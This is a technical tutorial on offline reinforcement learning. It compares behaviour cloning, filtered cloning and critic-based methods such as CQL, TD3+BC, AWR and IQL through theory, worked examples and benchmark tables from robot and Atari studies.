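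If we ignore the hidden constants, then for a task with 50 states and an effective length of 100, cloning has the better guarantee only if $C^*$ is below about 1.0045 with 100,000 records, or about 1.00045 with ten million. With more data, the demonstrator must be closer to perfect for cloning to keep its advantage.

These are upper limits on the loss, and cloning may lose much less than its limit, as it does with the earlier demonstrator who always plays an arm worth 0.01 less than the best. The ½ is also approximate. If only one arm gives any reward and the demonstrator plays it 80% of the time, $C^*$ is 1.25 and the clone loses 0.2, while the first term alone would give 0.125.

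When the demonstrator is optimal, no method beats cloning in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues proved that any learner loses at least order $|\mathcal S|H/N$ on some task, and cloning matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. If an optimal demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the clone chooses the right action in every recorded state. All of its loss then comes from states missing from the data, where a learner with rewards also has to guess. The theorem assumes that states are unrelated to each other, but a neural network generalises between similar states, so in practice either cloning or offline reinforcement learning could do better.

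### When rewards help with expert data

An expert's data can fit the task badly even if every recorded action is right. Suppose an expert guided a robot through a maze from many starting points, but the robot will always start at the entrance. The data then cover the route from the entrance more thinly than the expert's own runs from there would, so $C^*$ is above 1. Kumar and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning did better than cloning when the starting points changed in this way. Their guarantees don't fully explain why, since a clone with enough data would also match the expert from the entrance. One possible reason is that the expert, and therefore the clone, picks at random among moves the expert is indifferent between, whereas a pessimistic learner can choose the move that leads to well-recorded states.

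Tasks also differ in how often the exact action matters. Kumar and colleagues call a state *non-critical* if it has a large set of actions $a$ that are all nearly optimal,

$$\max_{a'} Q^*(s,a') - Q^*(s,a) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{H},$$

where $Q^*$ is the value under the optimal policy and $\varepsilon$ is small, while the other actions are clearly worse. In a *critical* state only a few actions will do. A robot crossing a wide room can head in many directions and still get out, but at the doorway it must steer accurately. A robot hand can approach a cup along many paths, but has to close its fingers in the right place.

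Rewards are most useful in the non-critical states. There, a near-expert's data contain many good actions and an occasional bad one, which the clone repeats about as often as the demonstrator did. A learner that uses rewards needs to find just one of the many good actions, and its chance of missing them all falls exponentially with the number of records in that state. Neither method has this advantage at the doorway. Kumar and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning can do at least as well as cloning if an episode contains about one critical step on average.

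However, their proof requires every action to appear a minimum number of times in every state and $C^*$ to be at most $1+1/N$. Under the second condition, the whole dataset is expected to contain less than one record of a non-optimal action, so the two conditions can hardly both hold. The proof is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it matters in practice.

Finally, a dataset that contains mistakes can be more useful than one that doesn't. Expert episodes rarely include errors, so they rarely show how to recover from one. If a clone makes a mistake and reaches a state the expert never visited, it has nothing to copy. Noisy data include mistakes, their consequences and some recoveries, and a critic can learn from all of these. Kumar and colleagues proved an upper bound on the loss when noisy data cover the optimal route well. The bound grows with the task's length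 $H$ as $\sqrt H$, compared with $H$ for cloning expert data. But the loss in their setting can't exceed 1, and with the values they choose the $\sqrt H$ bound is above 1 for any amount of data, so the case for noisy data rests on experiments.

### Experiments with expert and noisy data

Kumar and colleagues began with 10-by-10 mazes with walls and lava, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a different direction from the one commanded. One maze had a single critical state per route, another had three, and in the third every state was critical. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy with the usual starting point. Offline reinforcement learning did much better when the starting point changed or when the data included episodes from a random policy.

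They then compared cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL) on 11 harder tasks with expert data: mazes for a four-legged robot, a robot arm working from camera images, and a simulated hand with human demonstrations. Untuned CQL scored below cloning on nine tasks and above it on one. After tuning that used only the recorded data, CQL scored above cloning on eight and below it on two. They added dropout to the critic if its values kept falling during training, and a different regulariser if the values levelled off. For cloning, but not for CQL, they reported the best version found during training, which gave cloning an advantage.

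Each result is an average over only three seeds, and some of the eight wins are too small to mean much. On one of the hand tasks, CQL succeeded in 74.1% of attempts and cloning in 73.0%, with an uncertainty of at least six points on each. The gains with the robot arm were much clearer. The arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, and in two versions of the task something blocked the drawer.

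| What blocks the drawer | Cloning, expert data | Untuned CQL, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Another drawer, left open | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| An object | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Every dataset held 5,000 episodes. The expert data contained only successful episodes from a scripted controller. The noisy data came from a less reliable version of the same script, which opened drawers in 40–50% of attempts. Switching from cloning to tuned CQL on the expert data added 9 to 32 percentage points. Then switching to the noisy data added another 40 to 62, so changing the data helped more than changing the method.

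It is unclear how much of that second gain required a critic. Kumar and colleagues don't report results for cloning only the noisy script's successful episodes on these tasks, and some of those episodes presumably included recoveries from mistakes. The clones of the expert data were also surprisingly weak, given that they were trained on 5,000 flawless episodes.

A better clone might have narrowed the gap. A standard clone predicts one average action with some spread around it, so it may steer into an obstacle that half the demonstrations pass on the left and half on the right. Diffusion and consistency policies can represent both routes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that cloning with such policies matches many established offline methods on D4RL without using rewards.

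On seven Atari games, Kumar and colleagues replaced half of the steps in a million-step expert dataset with exploration by an untrained or barely trained agent. CQL trained on this mixture beat cloning trained on the full expert data on five of the games, while cloning did better on Pong and Q\*bert.

### Filtered cloning

If the data mix good and bad episodes, the simplest remedy is to rank the episodes by return and clone the best. Filtering needs only one score per episode and no critic, so it avoids extrapolation error. Suppose a skilled operator succeeds 90% of the time and a beginner 10%, and each records the same number of episodes. Nine in ten of the successful episodes then come from the skilled operator, even if the data don't include who recorded each one.

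In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) tested this on the three running robots from D4RL. They moved each episode's total reward to its last step, kept the best 10% of episodes and cloned those. The scores are averages over the three robots, with five seeds each.

| Data | Cloning everything | Cloning the best 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
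| Medium | 53.9 | 60.8 | 43.9 |
| Medium-replay | 14.6 | 69.4 | 49.0 |
| Medium-expert | 47.7 | 104.6 | 29.4 |

Filtering helped a lot on the two mixed datasets, where the best episodes are much better than the average. It helped little on medium data, which come from a single half-trained agent, and on Hopper's medium data it did slightly worse than cloning everything. So the spread of returns described earlier is a useful guide to whether filtering is worth trying.

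The results with a robot arm were similar. In a cube-lifting task, only 244 of the 1,500 recorded episodes had succeeded. A policy cloned from all the episodes succeeded in 46% of attempts, one cloned from only the successes in 94%, and CQL in 60%. When the arm had to move a can, the rates were 45%, 84% and 0%. These comparisons probably understate how well CQL can perform. Omori and colleagues took its settings from an earlier study, and Kumar and Hong's results show how much tuning can change its performance. The reward also came only at the end, so the critic had to propagate it back through as many as 1,000 steps. Even so, an engineer who can't tune a critic has good reason to try filtering first.

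Filtering discards most of the data, which makes the policy more likely to reach states absent from its training data. In the cloning guarantee, keeping 10% of the episodes multiplies the second term by ten. Performance may suffer less in practice. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, found that cloning a random 1–5% of a D4RL dataset gave about 90% of the performance of cloning all of it. In most of their datasets, though, they had replaced the recorded actions with those of a single near-expert policy. Real demonstrators are less consistent, and performance levelled off more slowly on the original expert data.

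The discarded episodes also contain information that a clone can't use. They show which actions lead to failure, and some go well until a single late mistake.

### How filtering can reward luck

A high return may come from a good decision or from a lucky outcome, and a filter treats both alike. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) gives an example with a gamble. Among the episodes that returned 1, two-thirds took a safe action worth 1 and a third took a gamble that loses 2.5 on average. A learner that copies those episodes gambles a third of the time and averages

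$$\tfrac13\times(-2.5) + \tfrac23\times 1 \approx -0.17,$$

although the safe action alone would have earned 1. More data wouldn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that a policy that exactly imitates the successful episodes can't have a lower success rate than the demonstrator. This seems to contradict the gamble example, but Russo assumes that each episode either succeeds or fails and that only the success rate matters. In the gamble, the filter selects episodes that returned 1, while the learner aims for a high average return, which also depends on the size of the losses. Russo warns of this mismatch when someone defines success by setting a threshold on a graded return.

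Even with a true success label, filtering may achieve very little. If $Q(s,a)$ is the chance of eventual success after an action and $V(s)$ the demonstrator's average chance in that state, Bayes' rule gives the filtered policy as

$$\pi_+(a\mid s) = \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}.$$

The earlier demonstrator took action A 90% of the time and action B 10%. If A succeeds half the time and B 80% of the time, the demonstrator's average success rate is 53%. A clone trained only on the successes takes B with probability $0.1\times0.8/0.53$, or 15%, and succeeds 54.5% of the time, whereas always taking B would succeed 80% of the time. Russo showed that, for a single decision, the relative improvement from filtering equals the variance of $Q$ over the demonstrator's actions divided by $V^2$, which is 2.9% here. Filtering therefore improves almost nothing when the demonstrator hardly varies its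 actions.

An engineer can use the same identity as a check without running new trials. If the filtered policy is nearly identical to a clone of all the data, filtering has gained almost nothing.

Some methods condition on the return instead of discarding episodes. They learn which actions the demonstrator took before each level of return, then choose the actions associated with a high return. Decision Transformer, the best-known example, averaged 75.4 over the nine D4RL datasets in Omori and colleagues' study, compared with 78.2 for filtered cloning. Like filtered cloning, these methods can imitate actions that were followed by high returns only through luck. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) concludes that the approach is promising for deterministic tasks with high-quality data, but is unlikely to be a general solution.

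### One step of improvement

A critic can separate skill from luck because it averages the good and bad outcomes of similar actions, but it risks extrapolation error. One-step improvement limits this error by using the demonstrator's own next action in the critic's target, as in Blondé and colleagues' test. The learner then improves the policy only once, regularizing it toward the data.

Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021) compared this with continual alternation in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, using the same code and the same penalty on distance from the demonstrator for both. They tried six penalty weights for each method and averaged the results over ten seeds.

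| D4RL data | One step | Continual alternation |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 54.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 102.1 | 82.7 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 16.3 |

One step did better than continual alternation on all the medium data, but worse on the random data for two of the three robots. Brandfonbrener and colleagues traced the failures of continual alternation to two causes. Fewer records bear on the policy's value as it moves away from the demonstrator, and each round of improvement exploits errors in the critic that the next round builds on. To remain stable, continual alternation also needed a stronger penalty for departing from the demonstrator, so stopping after one step let the learner imitate less closely. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recommend one step when the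 demonstrator is fairly good and coverage is incomplete, and more steps when the dataset is large and coverage is good.

If training stops after one round of evaluation and improvement, the policy can miss a better path because the critic values every action as if the demonstrator would take over afterwards. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The upper path always earns 0.3. The lower path leads to a junction where a left turn earns 1 and a right turn earns nothing, and the demonstrator turned left only 10% of the time. The critic scores the lower path at 0.1, so the improved policy takes the upper path and earns 0.3. It would turn left at the junction, but it never gets there. A second round would evaluate the improved policy, including its left turn, so the lower path would score 1 and the robot would take it.

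Long tasks with poor demonstrators contain many such junctions, and each may need its own round of improvement. On the Atari data with half exploration, CQL beat one-step improvement on five of the seven games in Kumar and colleagues' tests, with wide margins on some, such as Seaquest (125 against 23) and Asterix (158 against 30). They tuned the one-step method by running it in the games, but used a single temperature throughout, and its results varied greatly from game to game.

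### Joining parts of different trajectories

A learner can do better than every recorded episode if it combines the good parts of several. *Should I use offline RL or imitation learning?* (Kumar, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) illustrates this with a maze in which a robot must travel from A to D. No recorded path goes from A to D, but paths that cross at a point E together contain the whole route.

Suppose one recording runs from A through E to a dead end, and another runs from C through E to D, where the reward is 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and D three steps beyond E, the critic learns from the second recording that the move from E toward D is worth $0.9^2=0.81$. If the critic's update uses the best recorded move from E, the first recording's step into E is worth $0.9 \times 0.81 \approx 0.73$, and further updates carry the value back to A. The learned policy follows the first recording from A to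 E and the second from E to D.

Filtered cloning discards the first recording because it ended in failure, which leaves no data at A. Plain cloning keeps both recordings but chooses randomly between the two exits at E. One-step improvement can also join recordings, but it may join the wrong ones because it estimates each part's value from what the demonstrator did next.

This explains a pattern in the benchmarks. Most of D4RL's running datasets contain some complete episodes that went well, and imitation-style methods perform about as well as offline reinforcement learning on them. In the maze tasks, many of the recordings cover only part of a route, and methods that copy whole episodes by their return do much worse. Cloning does well in mazes only when the policy is given a target location, which adds knowledge of how the task divides into parts.

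The picture of crossing paths is too simple for most robots, because with many joints and continuous positions, two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, studied joining with agents that moved boxes around a grid. In one task, agents practised moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the board and then had to move them to the opposite quarter. Critics whose targets used their own later estimates did slightly better than critics trained on complete observed returns, but both could join experience. Enlarging the network mattered more than the choice of target, and performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew.

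These agents gathered their own experience, so the results may not carry over to fixed datasets. They do suggest that joining depends on the critic generalising across similar states. The same generalisation causes extrapolation error when the critic gives similar values to states or actions whose true values differ, so joining works best where the data are dense enough to correct these errors.

### When the demonstrator is known to be an expert

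The newest large comparison supports cloning for expert data. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026) used either cloning or implicit Q-learning (IQL) to train single policies that each controlled 16 simulated walking robots. The *replay* data come from an agent's entire training, and the last dataset takes 70% of its steps from the early, unskilled part. Each figure is an average return over five seeds.

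| Data | Cloning, forward | IQL, forward | Cloning, backward | IQL, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 63.3 | 63.4 | 67.2 | 67.1 |
| Replay | 49.7 | 54.6 | 42.9 | 51.9 |
| 70% unskilled | 30.5 | 36.6 | 41.4 | 38.7 |

IQL and cloning tied on expert data. IQL did better on three of the four mixed datasets and cloning did better on the other, so mixed quality alone doesn't guarantee that a critic will help. On the forward data with 70% unskilled steps, IQL scored 79 on one two-legged robot when trained for it alone, but less than 1 when trained on all 16 robots together. Abe and colleagues attribute this drop to conflicting updates from differently built robots.

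The main evidence against cloning expert data is Kumar and Hong's results with the robot arm, which required a carefully tuned critic. Without that tuning, cloning usually performed better. An engineer who has expert data and can test only one or two policies should therefore clone. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that cloning is effective when few trials are possible, although its performance depends entirely on the dataset.

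The case for offline reinforcement learning is stronger if the task is long, the robot will start from new positions, or the engineer can add noisy attempts. Noisy attempts are often easy to collect. Kumar and Hong suggest running the clone and saving its episodes, including the failures, for a second round of offline training. This requires trying the policy on the real task, which may be acceptable for a robot arm but not for a treatment policy.

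When the demonstrator's quality is unknown, the returns are the best place to start. The table lists the method to try first, with plain cloning as a baseline in every case. "Broad" coverage means the data include the outcomes of several different actions in the states that matter.

| Demonstrator's quality | Coverage | Horizon | Rewards | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known expert | Narrow | Any | With or without | Cloning, with a policy that can represent several ways of acting |
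| Expert with slips, or new starting positions | Broad, including recoveries | Long | Yes | Full offline reinforcement learning, if tuning is possible |
| Unknown or mixed, with some episodes far better than the rest | The best episodes cover the usual starting positions | Any | One score per episode, with little luck in it | Filtered cloning |
| Unknown or fair, with similar returns throughout | Some variation around the usual actions | Short or medium | Yes | One-step improvement |
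| Poor overall, but with good parts in different episodes | Broad, with many similar states across episodes | Long | Yes | Full offline reinforcement learning |
| Unknown or mixed | Any | Any | No | Have someone label successes, then filtered cloning |
| Poor | Narrow | Any | With or without | More data, and cloning only if the demonstrator's results are acceptable |

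## Choosing the form and size of the pull

One-step improvement and full offline reinforcement learning both use a critic to improve the policy while pulling it back toward the recorded actions. This pull takes several forms, each with its own strength parameter, and a value that works for one form can be far too strong or too weak for another.

### Squared distance to the recorded actions

TD3+BC charges the policy for the squared distance between its action and the recorded one. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made it by changing one line of an online algorithm and rescaling the states. With the imitation weight $\alpha$ on the cloning term, the policy maximises

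$$\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal D}\big[\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \alpha\,\lVert \pi(s)-a\rVert^2\,\big].$$

Suppose the dataset holds several actions for one state, with average $\bar a$. Their mean squared distance from the policy's action is $\lVert\pi(s)-\bar a\rVert^2$ plus their own spread, which the policy can't change, so the pull is toward the average recorded action. If the critic's estimate peaks at an action $c$ and falls off around it as $k\lVert a-c\rVert^2$, the best action is

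$$(1-w)\,c + w\,\bar a, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{k+\alpha}.$$

With $k=1$ and $\alpha=0.4$, $w$ is 0.29, so the policy moves 29% of the way from the critic's favourite to the demonstrator's average.

This form gives every action a finite penalty. When motor commands run from −1 to 1, the squared distance is at most 4 per motor, and a large enough overestimate by the critic will outweigh it. Even so, with one setting for 15 D4RL datasets, Fujimoto and Gu's method scored a total of 979, against 975 for the strongest rival and 764 for CQL. It trained in 39 minutes, while the strongest rival took more than two hours and CQL more than four.

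### The KL penalty and weighted cloning

A Kullback–Leibler penalty charges for changing the demonstrator's action frequencies. The exponential formula given earlier for its best policy takes two lines to derive. In one state, the learner maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a) - \alpha\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives $\log\pi(a) = \log\beta(a) + Q(a)/\alpha + \text{constant}$, and so $\pi(a)\propto\beta(a)\exp(Q(a)/\alpha)$.

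The less often the demonstrator took an action, the higher its estimated value must now be for the policy to choose it often. If the demonstrator took one action 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, the policy chooses them equally often only when the rarer action's estimated value is higher by $\alpha\log 900$, or $6.8\alpha$. The policy gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator never took, however high the critic estimates its value.

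The formula needs $\beta$, but the learner has only samples from it. Wu and colleagues either fit a clone first and use its probabilities, or train a second network to estimate the divergence directly. They can also subtract the penalty inside the critic's target, so that later departures from $\beta$ also lower an action's estimated value. With $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted penalties for a policy that departs equally at every step then add up to 100 times the penalty for one step. In their preliminary tests, the strength of the penalty significantly affected performance.

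*Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) does not need $\beta$. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019) derives the same exponential policy, then fits a network to it by cloning the recorded actions with weights $\exp(A(s,a)/\tau)$. The recorded actions already occur with the demonstrator's frequencies, so the weights supply only the exponential factor. The temperature $\tau$ plays the same role as $\alpha$. In the earlier example, the demonstrator took action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, and their advantages were −0.03 and 0.27. At $\tau=0.1$ the weights are 0.74 and 14.9, and the weighted clone chooses B 69% of the time, the same as under the KL penalty with $\alpha=0.1$.

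### A penalty on the critic

CQL leaves the policy's objective alone and changes the values that the policy sees. In the form given by *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the critic minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}Q(s,a) - \mathbb E_{a\sim\beta}Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $y$ is the usual target. The second term is the penalty that Blondé and colleagues added to CRR, with the policy's own actions in place of random ones. If the critic can set each value separately, the minimum is at

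$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\Big).$$

The penalty lowers the critic's estimate of an action when the policy takes it more often than the demonstrator did. In the earlier example, actions A and B have targets of 0.5 and 0.8. With $\alpha=0.1$, if the policy chose each half the time, A would score 0.54 and B only 0.40, so the policy would move back toward A. It settles at choosing B 37% of the time, when both actions score 0.53. If the targets are right, that policy is worth 0.61, so the critic underestimates it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the critic underestimates the policy's value more generally if the policy changes slowly between updates and the penalty is large enough.

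Levine and colleagues explain that the ordinary error term anchors the values of recorded actions, so with a well-chosen $\alpha$, the penalty mostly lowers the values of untried actions that the critic overrates. If $\alpha$ is too large, the critic becomes what *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "uselessly pessimistic".

The same value of $\alpha$ can produce a different strength of pull in different forms. At $\alpha=1$, the KL penalty and CQL's penalty both lead the policy to choose B 13% of the time. At $\alpha=0.1$, the policy chooses B 69% of the time with the KL penalty and 37% with CQL's.

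| Form | Number that sets the pull | For closer copying | Treatment of unrecorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | Weight on the distance | Raise it | A finite charge that grows with distance |
| KL penalty | Weight on the divergence | Raise it | Probability zero |
| Weighted cloning | Temperature | Raise it | No part in the policy's training |
| Critic penalty | Weight on the penalty | Raise it | Value falls without limit if the policy keeps choosing them |

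These are ideal cases, since a neural network generalises between similar actions and can still produce one that nobody recorded.

### Making a weight carry over between tasks

All of these numbers depend on the scale of the rewards. In the squared-distance example, multiplying every reward by ten makes the curvature $k$ ten times larger, so $w$ drops from 0.29 to 0.04 and the policy almost stops imitating. The cloning term doesn't grow with the rewards, because its range depends only on the range of the actions.

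Fujimoto and Gu's remedy is to divide by the average size of the critic's values:

$$\lambda = \frac{2.5}{\frac1N\sum_{i}|Q(s_i,a_i)|},$$

where $\lambda$ multiplies the critic in the policy's objective. They compute the average on each small batch of data and treat it as a constant when they update the policy. If the average value is 10, $\lambda$ is 0.25, and if it is 348, $\lambda$ is 0.007. The division also keeps the size of the policy's updates similar across tasks. With it in place, settings of 2 and 3 gave practically the same results on D4RL. Performance began to drop on some datasets at 1 and at 4, which are imitation weights of 1 and 0.25.

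Normalisation can still make the difference between two actions very small when both values are large in magnitude, as in the earlier example of a constant bonus. This also happens in long tasks. Suppose a robot in a maze receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and $\gamma=0.995$. A position 300 steps from the goal is worth −155.5, and one 299 steps away is worth −155.3. After division by an average magnitude of about 155, a useful step is worth only 0.0014 more than a wasted one. A cloning penalty of ordinary size would far outweigh that difference.

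Tasks seem to need very different weights even when the critic is normalised. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report that normalising the critic makes their method less sensitive to the weight and gives all tasks a common range to search, but their chosen weights still run from 0.0003 to 10. When they tuned a rival method, Flow Q-Learning, on nine D4RL running datasets, it performed almost equally well with and without normalisation. Tuning the weight for each dataset can already account for the critic's scale, so normalisation matters when the weight is chosen some other way.

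### When the average of two good actions is bad

The squared-distance pull can cause the same crash as plain cloning when half the demonstrators steered left around an obstacle ($a=-1$) and half steered right ($a=1$). Driving straight on ($a=0$) means a collision. Let the critic be exactly right, with $Q(a)=1-(a^2-1)^2$, so that both detours are worth 1 and the collision is worth 0. The average recorded action is 0, and the policy maximises

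$$1-(a^2-1)^2-\alpha(a^2+1),$$

which gives $a^2 = 1-\alpha/2$ for weights up to 2. At $\alpha=0.4$ the policy steers to 0.89 on one side and gets 0.96. At $\alpha=1$ it steers to 0.71 and gets 0.75. At $\alpha=2$ or more it drives into the obstacle, even though every demonstrator acted perfectly and the critic makes no errors.

Changing the penalty alone doesn't fix this. The exponential policy under a KL penalty would keep both detours, but a network that outputs one bell-shaped distribution can't represent it. Chae and colleagues fitted such a distribution to recorded actions that formed four separate clusters, and its peak fell in the middle of them, where there were almost no data.

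A *flow policy* can represent separate clusters. It turns random noise into an action in small steps, so different draws of noise can end in different clusters. In Chae and colleagues' test, a flow model reproduced all four clusters. Their pull compares the action of a flow clone of the data with the action the policy being trained produces from the same noise. If the clone goes left for a given draw, the policy is pulled left for that draw, so it isn't pulled toward the average of the two detours.

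### What a wrong weight costs: an illustration

A small calculation shows how uncertainty about the demonstrator affects the best weight. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an experimental result. Suppose there is one best action. The critic's best guess misses it by a random error with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and the demonstrator's action misses it by an independent random error with variance $\sigma_d^2$. Both errors average zero. The learner takes $(1-w)$ times the critic's guess plus $w$ times the demonstrator's action, so its expected squared error is

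$$(1-w)^2\sigma_c^2 + w^2\sigma_d^2, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad w=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_d^2}.$$

If the critic's variance is 0.25, the best $w$ is 0.96 for a good demonstrator with a variance of 0.01, and 0.20 for a poor one with a variance of 1. If the demonstrator is equally likely to be either, the learner should use the average of the two variances, 0.505, which gives a $w$ of 0.33.

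| Share given to the demonstrator | Loss if the demonstrator is good | Loss if the demonstrator is poor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (best for the good one) | 0.010 | 0.925 |
| 0.33 (best at even odds) | 0.113 | 0.221 |
| 0.20 (best for the poor one) | 0.160 | 0.200 |

The compromise is much closer to the poor demonstrator's weight, because treating a poor demonstrator as good adds 0.725 to the loss, while the opposite mistake adds only 0.15. Even if the demonstrator is 90% likely to be good, $w$ should be 0.70. Knowing the demonstrator's quality would cut the average loss from 0.167 to 0.105, so a reliable estimate would be useful.

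With a squared-distance penalty, an imitation weight of $\alpha$ gives a share of $w=\alpha/(k+\alpha)$. The best weight is therefore $\alpha = k\,\sigma_c^2/\sigma_d^2$, which is $25k$ for the good demonstrator and $0.25k$ for the poor one. Because these differ by a factor of 100, a search for the weight should try values that grow by a roughly constant factor, such as 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

The model's most serious omission is that a critic's errors grow with distance from the data. The model keeps the variance at 0.25 however far the critic's highest-scoring action is from the data, so ignoring the demonstrator never gives a loss above 0.25. Suppose that action is untried and its variance is really 4. With the poor demonstrator, a $w$ of 0.20 then gives a loss of 2.6, while the best $w$, 0.80, gives a loss of 0.8. A poor demonstrator is then worth following closely, as in the earlier case of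 poor and narrow data.

The other assumptions can fail too. The critic's errors don't average to zero, because a policy that searches for high values finds the critic's overestimates. The demonstrator's errors don't average to zero either if the demonstrator always makes the same mistake. The two sets of errors aren't independent, because the critic learned from the demonstrator's records. An action between two others may be worse than both, as with the obstacle.

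### Following the critic's slope or reweighting the data

The squared-distance form and weighted cloning use the critic in different ways. The first changes the policy's action in whatever direction the critic's estimate rises, which is a *policy gradient*, while the cloning term pulls back. The second only decides how much each recorded action counts. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, compared them in 15,488 training runs. They trained each critic first and then extracted policies from the same critic by different methods, so differences between the policies came from the extraction. A third method sampled actions from a clone and took the one with the highest estimated value. They tuned every method separately for each amount of data, and averaged the scores over those amounts and eight seeds. These are the results with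 IQL's critic:

| Task | Weighted cloning | Policy gradient with cloning | Best of several cloned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Cheetah, exploratory data | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Ant in a large maze, many goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Ant in a large maze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen tasks | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| D4RL Walker2d | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| D4RL Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
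| Robot arm from images, many goals | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The policy gradient matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and critic. Its lead was largest on the exploratory data, which are diverse and highly suboptimal. A learner with such data has to move far from the demonstrator's usual actions, and the data are varied enough to train a critic that can guide it.

Park and colleagues suggest three reasons. The first is that weighted cloning produces only blends of recorded actions, while a policy gradient can move beyond them. When the best action lies outside the recorded range, weighted cloning can't produce it at any temperature.

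The second is that large weights waste data. If one record has a weight of $e^{10}$ and the other 999 each have a weight of $e^2$, the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives fewer than two records. In the smallest version of the maze dataset, weighted cloning at a low temperature overfitted badly.

Finally, every weight is positive, so the method makes even the worst recorded action more probable. In continuous control, hardly any state occurs twice, so a large enough network can memorise the single action recorded in each state, whatever its weight, and the result is plain cloning. Positive weights would do no harm if each state came with several actions, because giving more probability to the actions with larger weights would leave less for the others.

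Park and colleagues conclude that engineers should always use the policy gradient, but their tuning favours it. The case for weighted cloning is strongest when tuning is impossible. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) describes AWR as simple and stable, with competitive results on a range of control tasks. AWR's temperature hardly mattered in Blondé and colleagues' sweep. IQL, which did best with a single random setting, normally extracts its policy by weighted cloning.

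Because the temperature in weighted cloning barely changes the result, tuning it can't correct for a poor demonstrator. On the exploratory Walker data, weighted cloning still performed poorly even when Park and colleagues set the temperature very low. An engineer who can test several policies should therefore prefer the policy gradient, especially with varied data from a weak demonstrator. If the engineer can test only one, weighted cloning is less likely to fail badly.

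### Failure in unfamiliar states

The pull acts only in recorded states, because the training objective includes no others. In use, the policy also reaches unrecorded states. Park and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing policies' actions with a trained expert's on the training data, on held-out data of the same kind, and in the states the policy itself visited. They then took agents trained offline with IQL and trained them further online on six D4RL tasks.

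In many of the tasks, practice reduced errors in the states that the agents visited, while errors on the recorded and held-out data stayed flat. This suggests that offline training had already reduced those errors about as far as it could. Of the three measures, the error in visited states also predicted performance best, though it is imperfect because an action can differ from the expert's and still be good.

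A disappointing score may therefore have little to do with the imitation weight. If the policy acts well in familiar states and fails in new ones, a stronger pull toward the recorded actions won't necessarily help, because the pull doesn't reach the new states. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions on a maze and a pen-turning task. Performance generally improved as the data covered more states, even though the recorded actions got worse.

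They also tried adjusting the finished policy in use. Before each step, the robot shifts its chosen action a little in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises:

$$a \leftarrow a + \eta\,\nabla_a Q(s,a),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. This improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. It loosens the pull after training, and it works only if the critic generalises to the new states better than the policy does.

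### How sensitive recent methods are

Flow policies removed much of the averaging problem, but they still need a well-chosen imitation weight. *Q-Flow* (Doo, Jeon et al., 2026) trained a flow policy on OGBench, a newer benchmark of long mazes and manipulation tasks, and varied this weight by one step on either side of the chosen value. The success rates are percentages, with the weights in brackets.

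| Task | Weaker pull | Chosen weight | Stronger pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a large maze | 98 (0.1) | 95 (0.2) | 93 (0.5) |
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 61 (0.5) | 87 (1) | 5 (2) |
| Moving two cubes | 12 (1) | 27 (2) | 28 (5) |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 6 (10) | 19 (20) | 20 (50) |

Whether it is worse to set the imitation weight too high or too low depends on the task. Doubling the weight ruined performance on the humanoid task, while halving it ruined performance on the cube and puzzle tasks. In each case, the opposite change did much less harm or none. An engineer therefore can't avoid the risk by always erring toward more imitation, or always toward less. Doo and colleagues don't explain why performance on the humanoid task collapsed.

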